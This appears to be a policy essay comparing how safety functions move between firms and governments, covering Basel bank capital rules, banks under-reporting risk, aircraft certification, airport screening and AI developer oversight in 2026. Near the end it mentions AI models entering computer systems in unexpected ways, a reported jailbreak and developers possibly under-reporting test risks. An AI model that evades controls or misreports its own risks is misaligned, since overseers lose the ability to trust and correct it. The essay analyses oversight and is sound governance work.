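The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, published its first accord in 1988. The committee has no legal power, so each country has to write the standards into its own rules. The accord sorted assets into a few broad categories with fixed risk weights, such as 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for loans to companies, and required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A loan to a profitable multinational needed as much capital as a loan of the same size to a failing restaurant chain. Plosser and Santos write in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that the common standard was praised but its simple weights were criticised.

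In 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to measure the risk of trading losses. Its second accord, Basel II, extended this to loans in 2004. A bank could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much it would lose if the borrower did. A formula in the rules turned these estimates into a risk weight.

Supervisors delegated the measuring to banks, but they wrote the formula, approved each bank's models and could withdraw their approval. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, gives the usual reason, that banking is too complex for regulators to do their own analysis. A bank that has lent to a company for 20 years has seen its accounts and late payments. Supporters also hoped that more accurate risk weights would reward careful lending.

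### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

Under the fixed weights, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 of company loans ($100 × 100% × 8%). If the bank's model produced a weight of 40 percent, the bank needed only $3.20 for the same loans.

The Basel II formula estimates the bank's losses in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 should be worse. It then subtracts the losses the bank expects in an average year. The weights below assume that the bank loses 45 percent of a loan when a company defaults and that the loan runs for two and a half years.

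| Estimated chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital for 100 of loans (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 percent | 40 percent | 3.2 |
| 0.5 percent | 70 percent | 5.6 |
| 1 percent | 92 percent | 7.4 |
| 1.5 percent | 106 percent | 8.4 |

Small differences in the estimated chance of default can greatly change how much capital a bank must hold, especially for the safest borrowers. Estimating the chance at one in 600 instead of one in 200 cuts the required capital by more than 40 percent, and it takes a long time to find out which estimate was right.

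### How accurate were the banks' figures?

German banks moved to the model-based rules in stages, so loans under the old and new rules existed side by side and could be compared. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) did this using records of individual loans. The default rates that banks estimated for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the old rules, yet they carried much lower risk weights.

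A bank that underestimates a default rate by one percentage point, at 0.5 percent instead of 1.5 percent, holds a third less capital than the formula requires for the true rate (calculated from the table). The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the model-based rules, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

The financial crisis doesn't seem to explain the error. It began soon after Germany adopted the rules and caused defaults that a model built on calmer years would have missed, but it hit borrowers under both sets of rules. An earlier version of the study, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the estimates for loans under the traditional approach. The comparison can't show whether managers deliberately chose low estimates or their modellers were too optimistic. Either way, Behn and colleagues found that large banks benefited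 from lower capital charges and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks without models.

Researchers can also test a bank's risk estimates against other banks' estimates, without waiting for defaults. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower, so they should reach similar estimates of its chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The result held after they controlled for lasting differences between banks, so habitual differences in modelling can't explain it. The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

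In the 2014 version of their paper, Plosser and Santos found that estimates of the chance of default differed by up to one percentage point across a portfolio. A gap that size could increase a typical loan portfolio's ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by as much as 33 percent. For example, a bank could report a ratio of 12 percent instead of 9 percent without raising money from shareholders.

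This method shows which banks reported less risk, but it can't establish whose estimates were accurate. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) examined nine large American banks and also found that they disagreed widely about the same loans, but only a few had consistently high or low estimates. Much of the disagreement may therefore be honest. Both findings can be true, because a bank could lower its estimates when it runs short of capital without having the lowest estimates overall.

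### Trading losses

Trading gives much faster feedback than lending. A bank reports its "value at risk", usually the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100 (about two or three days a year). Each day with a larger loss counts as a violation. Under the 1996 rules, a bank's required capital was at least three times its estimate for a ten-day period. Starting with the fifth violation in a year, that multiplier rose in steps to a maximum of four.

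Suppose an accurate model would estimate the bank's risk at $10 million, but the bank reports $8 million. Its capital requirement falls from $30 million to $24 million. If it then has eight violations in a year, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.75 and the requirement returns to $30 million. The penalty cancels the reduction only after the violations have occurred, and in a calm year there may be too few to trigger it. A bank in trouble may well care more about this quarter's capital than next year's penalty.

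*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more violations in the following quarter. The paper's first draft reported three times as many violations after a fall of one standard deviation. The data covered banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable figures.

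A turbulent market could produce this pattern without any dishonesty, because it reduces a bank's capital and also causes losses that a model based on quieter days would miss. To separate the two explanations, the researchers examined a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. Their results there support the view that saving capital was a cause, though they don't show what anyone at a bank intended. A bank can under-report its risk without falsifying anything, through permitted choices such as how many years of past prices to use.

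### The output floor

The Basel Committee's members agreed on a partial remedy in December 2017. According to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026), the final standards limit some of the inputs to credit-risk models and end the use of models for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud and computer failures. They also include a stronger "output floor", which requires a bank to use risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard weights, whatever its models produce.

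In the example, the model reduced risk-weighted assets from 100 to 40. The floor raises them to 72.5, so the bank needs 5.8 of capital instead of 3.2. But the real floor applies to the bank's total, not to each group of loans. Suppose the bank has another 100 of loans with a standard weight of 100 percent and a model weight of 110 percent. The models give a total of 150, which is above the floor of 145, so the bank can keep the 40 percent weight on the first group.

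With the floor, the state takes back part of the function. The bank still measures its own risk, but the state limits how much that measurement can lower its capital requirement. Once a bank has reached the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. But a bank whose models give 90 percent of the standard figure has as much reason as before to bring the result down to 72.5 percent.

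The EU's floor has applied since January 2025. It is 55 percent in 2026, which would require 4.4 of capital in the single-portfolio example, and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Basel 3.1* by Bailey, who oversees prudential policy at the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The new rules on trading models follow a year later because the PRA wanted to see what other countries did, according to its *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*. Mok (2026) reports in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays faces an increase in risk-weighted assets, while Lloyds expects to benefit.

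### The American proposal

The largest American banks calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result, so a bank's model can raise its requirement but can't lower it below the standard figure (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies proposed replacing the two calculations with one. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), the proposal would end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk but keep them for trading, where frequent data make models easier to calibrate.

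For loans, the state would take back the whole calculation. For trading, it would nearly reverse what the Basel Committee agreed by making the standard figure a ceiling on the requirement instead of a basis for the floor. A bank with an approved model could then hold less capital if its model produced a lower figure, but would never have to hold more than the standard figure. Michael Barr, the only one of the seven Federal Reserve governors to vote against the proposal, objected in a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2026) that it fell below the international standard. He also warned of a "race to the bottom" among countries. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, pointed out in her statement for the Federal Reserve that dropping credit-risk models would mean higher capital requirements for American banks than for their foreign peers.

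Overall, the proposal and related changes would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by about 4.8 percent, or $42.1 billion, according to Jones Day. When a state takes back risk measurement from banks, it can still choose generous risk weights, and banks have more reason to lobby the people who write them. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the proposed rules. The Fed asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026). On 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise them (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

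### The objection to fixed weights

Standard weights treat different risks as equal, which is why regulators turned to models. A bank can exploit this by choosing the riskiest loans in each category, since they pay more interest for the same capital. Santos and his co-authors (2018) studied rules based on credit ratings and found that banks with less capital chose syndicated loans that were more exposed to swings in the whole market. An output floor can have a similar effect. If a bank's loans are safe enough for a 40 percent weight, the floor gives it a reason to replace some of them with riskier ones.

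Finer categories help. The American proposal would set weights for most home mortgages between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the loan's size relative to the property's value. Investment-grade company loans would get a weight of 65 percent instead of 100, which would reduce the capital required for $100 of loans from $8 to $5.20. But American law has barred regulators from relying on credit ratings since 2010, so banks would largely decide which companies qualify.

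Behn and colleagues, in a brief for the Cato Institute, argue for simpler and more transparent rules. Their evidence supports this for credit risk, where banks had wide discretion and supervisors had to wait years for results. It is less relevant to trading, where results can reveal a bad model within months.

### Developers and their own test results

AI developers also measure their own risk, and a bad evaluation result can mean costly safeguards or a delay. The bank studies suggest watching developers most closely when they are running out of money or falling behind their rivals, because they may then resemble a bank short of capital. Nobody has shown, though, that developers in this position report lower risks. Developers can also act on bad results, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

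The largest difference is that outcomes test a bank's risk estimates much better than a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk. A bank with 10,000 loans and an estimated default rate of 0.5 percent expects about 50 defaults a year. If 150 loans default, its risk model is probably wrong. Suppose a developer puts the chance of its AI model contributing to a catastrophe at one in 1,000 a year, when the true chance is one in 100. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9 percent on the developer's estimate and 99 percent in reality, so an outsider learns almost nothing from such a year. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, because the probabilities would be about 99 and 90 percent.

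Some AI failures happen often enough to check predictions against them. A developer can predict how often its classifiers will miss a known kind of jailbreak, and an outsider with access can count the misses, much as supervisors count trading violations. For rare catastrophes, Plosser and Santos's method is more useful because it doesn't need outcomes. A government could have several teams test the same model separately and see whether the developer's own results regularly show the least risk. If every team uses the same inadequate test, though, they may agree on a wrong result.

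For AI, the counterpart of an output floor would be a set of minimum safeguards that a developer must apply however well its model performs in tests. California's computing threshold is a little like the 1988 risk weights in being crude but harder to skew than a judgement about danger. Safeguards tied to such a threshold would burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Regulators would also have to guess how strict to make them, because they have no record of AI losses comparable to the decades of data on defaults behind bank rules.

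## What the cases share and where they differ

Safety functions moved in all nine cases, but in different ways and at very different speeds. The table shows the main shift in each case and, in the last column, what happened afterwards.

| Function | Holder before and after | Kind of shift | What came before | Time taken | Check on the new holder | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Developers, then developers and government institutes | Addition | AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | About nine months to the first US access agreements | Developers can refuse access | No, but CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026 |
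| Deciding on release (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Takeover | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Three days after launch | Courts and Congress, after the fact | Yes, after 18 days, though the department can reimpose the order |
| Enforcing AI safety policies | Developers alone, then developers and states or the EU | Addition | Voluntary policies from 2023 | Just over two years to California's law | Courts | Not so far |
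| Auditing AI developers | No settled holder, then private auditors under Illinois law | Delegation | State laws that few officials could check | About 18 months from the law to the first audits | Conflict-of-interest rules and a redacted public report | Not yet in force |
| Investigating AI incidents | Developers, then developers and public agencies | Addition | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | About three months | Courts | No |
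| Certifying aircraft | Designees chosen by the FAA, then company units | Delegation | Too few FAA engineers for complex aircraft | Four years | FAA oversight office | Partly in 2019, then returned by 2026 |
| Inspecting nuclear plants | NRC, then the NRC and INPO | Addition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | About nine months | NRC keeps all its powers | No |
| Screening air passengers | Airlines' contractors, then the TSA | Takeover | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | One year from the law | Inspector general's covert tests | Partly, at 20 airports |
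| Measuring bank risk | Supervisors' fixed weights, then banks' models | Delegation | Complaints that the weights were crude | Eight years | Supervisors approve each model | Partly, through the output floor |

The takeovers were quick because the government already had a law that let it act alone, or soon passed one. Delegation to aircraft manufacturers and banks took years. None of the nine main shifts was a withdrawal, although the revocation of Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 was a smaller shift of that kind.

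### Competence against control

*Competence versus Control* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2020) describes a problem common to many of these cases. A government that can't do a job itself needs an intermediary with the right expertise, staff or reputation. The more capable the intermediary, the harder it is to replace and the more easily it can resist instructions. The government can respond with tighter rules and closer supervision, but these may stop the intermediary from using or developing the skills it was chosen for. *The competence‐control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) treats this dilemma as inherent in governing through others and applies it to the bodies that help regulate the EU's common market.

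Aircraft certification fits the theory well. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers because they knew the aircraft best, and it delegated more findings to them as the MAX project went on. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. Taking back authority did not give the FAA the competence to use it well. The same office's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* judged those processes ineffective in October 2024, almost five years after FAA inspectors began signing every MAX certificate.

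A regulator that has delegated a job for long enough may no longer be able to do it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues this about public agencies that hand decisions to AI systems. Once the system has replaced human experts, the agency finds it hard to change or end the arrangement, because it has lost the skill and already spent the money. The same can happen when an agency hands the work to a company.

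Bank supervisors could return to standard risk weights, which are crude but require little knowledge of the borrower. The output floor therefore gives supervisors back some control but sacrifices some accuracy. No equivalent exists for flight-control software, so the FAA can reduce its dependence on Boeing only by hiring more people who understand the software.

AI testing fits the theory less well because no government gave the job to developers, who already had the competence. Governments have been trying to acquire some of their own. UK AISI has done this without gaining any control over developers. CAISI has skilled testers too, but Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to them.

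The trade-off also appears inside the US government. The White House has increased its control over CAISI by stopping it from publishing reports and, according to AP, asking its officials to report informally to a White House office. Over the same period, the center has lost staff. If researchers are leaving because they can no longer publish, the White House has gained control but made the center less competent. AP does not say why they are leaving, so this is only a possibility.

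### Functions follow capacity

The delegations fit this claim best, since the FAA had too few engineers, bank supervisors knew too little about borrowers, and Illinois has few officials who could audit a developer. But a shortage of capacity can also be an excuse for delegating. *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019), a report by FAA employees' unions, says that the unions asked managers why the agency wanted to delegate more. Managers cited a lack of resources, action by Congress, and manufacturers' worries that the FAA's involvement could delay their projects. The unions told them that the claim about resources was inaccurate.

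The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the clearest counter-example. The Commerce Department had skilled testers at CAISI, but their work seems to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to restore access.

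The claim is worth testing only if "capacity" means skill. A defender could argue that capacity includes legal power, and that Lutnick had that power. But hardly any case could then count against the claim, because a body that takes over a function nearly always has some power to do so.

Airport screening is another counter-example, because the TSA had no screeners when Congress gave it the job. Congress also supplied money and a deadline, so the TSA built the capacity after taking on the function.

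### Crises move functions towards the state

The essay in Just Security argued that effective AI governance would require either different incentives or a crisis. Several cases support the second possibility. The 11 September attacks led to a federal screening workforce, the MAX crashes led the FAA to take back the job of issuing final certificates, and the attack on Hugging Face led to public inquiries on both sides of the Atlantic.

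Three Mile Island is the counter-example, because the new inspectorate created after the accident was private, although the NRC also became stricter. The utilities probably had more reason than the airlines to keep control, since a government that mistrusted them could keep their reactors shut. The airlines had spent as little as possible on the job the government took over, so they lost little when they gave it up.

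The American response to the AI incidents of 2026 has shifted safety functions both toward the government and toward developers. The Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Yet the companies will do most of the work of policing themselves under September's accord, whose deadlines were set with the government. CNA reports that they agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process for stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

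### Performance moves more easily than legal responsibility

Boeing employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing still paid when its pilots deceived the agency. OpenAI likewise remained responsible for GPT-5.6 after the White House cleared it. California's legislators kept the outside auditors in SB 813 but removed the legal protection the bill had once offered developers who used them.

Airport screening and SB 53 are exceptions. In airport screening, the federal government accepted responsibility along with the work. SB 53 changed developers' legal responsibility but left them to write and apply their own policies.

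These exceptions suggest that a legislature can add to a company's responsibility fairly easily but has more trouble removing it. If a developer stops being liable for a certain kind of harm, victims or taxpayers bear the cost, and both can object. After 11 September, Congress was willing to put that cost on taxpayers.

### Shifts are later partly reversed

The FAA took back the MAX certificates 14 years after creating its company units. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) traces earlier forms of delegation to companies back to 1956, so the reversal came more than 60 years after the practice began. The FAA returned the certificates to Boeing in full less than seven years after taking them back. The Basel Committee agreed on its stronger output floor 13 years after it let banks model their loan losses. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days.

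INPO, the counter-example, has inspected nuclear plants since 1979, and the NRC has recently begun to rely on it more. It may have survived partly because it took no powers from the NRC, which therefore had none to recover when INPO failed at Davis-Besse.

The claim that these arrangements change over time is hard to disprove, because almost any institution changes in some respect if it lasts long enough. It is more informative that regulators in both aviation and banking took back the part that needed the least specialist knowledge. The FAA resumed inspecting finished aircraft, which its inspectors could do, but left most design findings with Boeing, even though the fault in the MAX was in its design. Bank supervisors limited how far a model could reduce the capital a bank must hold, but left most of the modelling to the bank.

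### What sets AI apart

AI models change much faster than the products in the older cases. Boeing needed about five years to get the first MAX approved. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were updating their models nearly every week, and that an expensive ability would become about ten times cheaper within a year. Rules can also become outdated when developers change how they build models. Ball notes that many legal thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main stage.

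Developers also hire the experts a regulator would need. At least two people involved in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to SB 53 have joined leading developers, and AP reported departures from CAISI the same month. Banks and aircraft manufacturers hire officials too, but their regulators have had decades to build permanent staff. Few people have the necessary AI skills, and a developer can offer them a far higher salary and access to its unreleased models.

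A handful of AI companies hold most of the evidence. Ball sees this as an advantage, because a state can monitor a few companies without a huge increase in its own capacity. The disadvantage is that outsiders see only what those companies record and share. A government can seize the wreckage of a crashed airliner, but the records of the Hugging Face attack were largely on OpenAI's own computers.

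Rivalry between states makes it harder for them to pool limited expertise. Nine foreign aviation authorities helped examine the FAA's work on the MAX, but in September 2026 American officials asked developers to keep new models from Britain, a close ally, until US agencies had tested them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report by a programme of China's World Internet Conference, says that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing to cooperate. The conference has an obvious interest in criticising American export controls, but Jay Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first shows similar thinking in Washington.

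There is also no agreed measure of failure for AI. Regulators can count deaths in aviation and defaults in banking, and airport testers know whether a fake gun got through. The closest equivalent for AI is a count of incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework* reports that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on data from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than 60 percent involved problems as different as digital security, privacy and transparency. The count also rises as more people use AI and more journalists write about it. Regulators can't use it to judge whether one developer is safer than another, or whether either is safe enough.

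### The case for state control

Supporters of state control argue that some risks are too serious for a company to decide whether anyone else may check its work. Some tests need classified knowledge, and only a government can compel every developer to take part. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill based on this view, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November 2026. Before releasing a powerful new model, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to check for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could get 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

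Peach Bottom supports this position because INPO's warnings achieved little until the NRC shut the plant. The TSA also supports it, but only for work that is easy to teach. The order against Anthropic weakens it because officials seem to have paid little attention to their own testers. Davis-Besse also weakens it because the NRC could have shut the reactor but let it run.

Gottheimer's bill allows for a lack of state capacity by letting the developer release the model if the NSA doesn't finish its review in time. We calculate that if the ten releases counted earlier for April to September 2026 had each used the full 60 days, with ten testers per model, the agency would have needed about 33 testers on average. With too few testers, the compulsory review could end up only delaying a release.

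### The case for licensed private governance

Under this system, the state decides which private specialist bodies are fit to check developers and leaves the checking to them. These bodies can pay higher salaries than the state and change their tests as models change. Several can also try different methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows which is best. Ball adds that developers may break antitrust law if they share certain information directly, so an outside body could help them exchange safety research.

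The FAA delegated extensively for years, and American airlines' safety record in that period supports the practice. Private screeners working under TSA rules also seem to perform about as well as federal ones. INPO shows that private inspectors can demand more than the law requires, although it has no licence and depends on a strong regulator.

The MAX and the banks' risk models are the strongest evidence against delegating safety functions to private bodies. In both cases, the state had approved the private body, and that body's interests influenced its results. Ball's scheme avoids part of this problem by separating the private body from the developer, whereas Boeing's unit consisted of Boeing employees. But the developer would still choose the body and probably pay it, as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The government would also need enough expertise to recognise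 a poor audit, and the FAA's experience suggests that delegation can reduce that expertise.

### The case for self-regulation with liability

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that critics of self-regulation compare real companies with an imaginary government, and that anyone who wants licences or compulsory audits must show that officials would do better, not just that companies have a profit motive and make mistakes. According to the paper, market pressure should make companies keep reducing the risks of their systems, especially where users can see the improvement. Liability adds to that pressure because companies have to pay for the harm they cause, and it doesn't require officials to predict that harm.

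The order against Anthropic and the NRC's failures are good evidence for this view. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also supports it, because the company held back a valuable product without a reported government order.

Airport screening before 2001 is strong evidence against self-regulation. Airlines had little reason to pay for better screening, since passengers couldn't judge its quality. The public can't see whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon either, so the condition the paper considers most favourable to self-regulation is missing where the danger is greatest. The 737 MAX crashes cast doubt on liability, since they killed 346 people even though Boeing knew it would have to answer for its aircraft. The threat of damages is weaker still if a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, because a bankrupt developer can't pay its victims.

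Relying on liability should also be judged by how real institutions work. Courts are slow, and victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them or what its developer knew. Each of the older industries had both liability and a regulator, so none of the nine cases shows liability working well without one.

### Limits of the comparison

The older cases are well known largely because something went wrong. Congress held a long inquiry into the MAX, but not into the many aircraft that company employees certified without trouble. The cases therefore can't show how often delegation fails, though the MAX alone could suggest that it usually does. INPO may create the opposite bias, because people who want private governance often choose it as their example, and fewer books are written about private inspectorates that achieved little.

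Most of the cases are also American, and only the bank rules are international in origin. The American experience may be a poor guide to other countries. Before 2001, for example, private airport screening had fewer staffing problems abroad than in the United States. China's filing system, under which the state has reviewed public AI services since 2023, would be a useful comparison for the release decision, but there is little public evidence about how well it works.

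The AI cases cover little more than three years, from July 2023 to December 2026. The FAA and the Basel Committee took more than a decade to change course, so the lack of a reversal in most of the AI rows means very little. The five AI cases also aren't independent. They involve many of the same companies and, since January 2025, the same American administration, so a change of president or one serious accident could alter several of them at once.

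Some of the evidence is secret, including CAISI's recent assessments. If those assessments show that government testers found serious flaws that developers had missed, the case for government testing is considerably stronger than it looks now.
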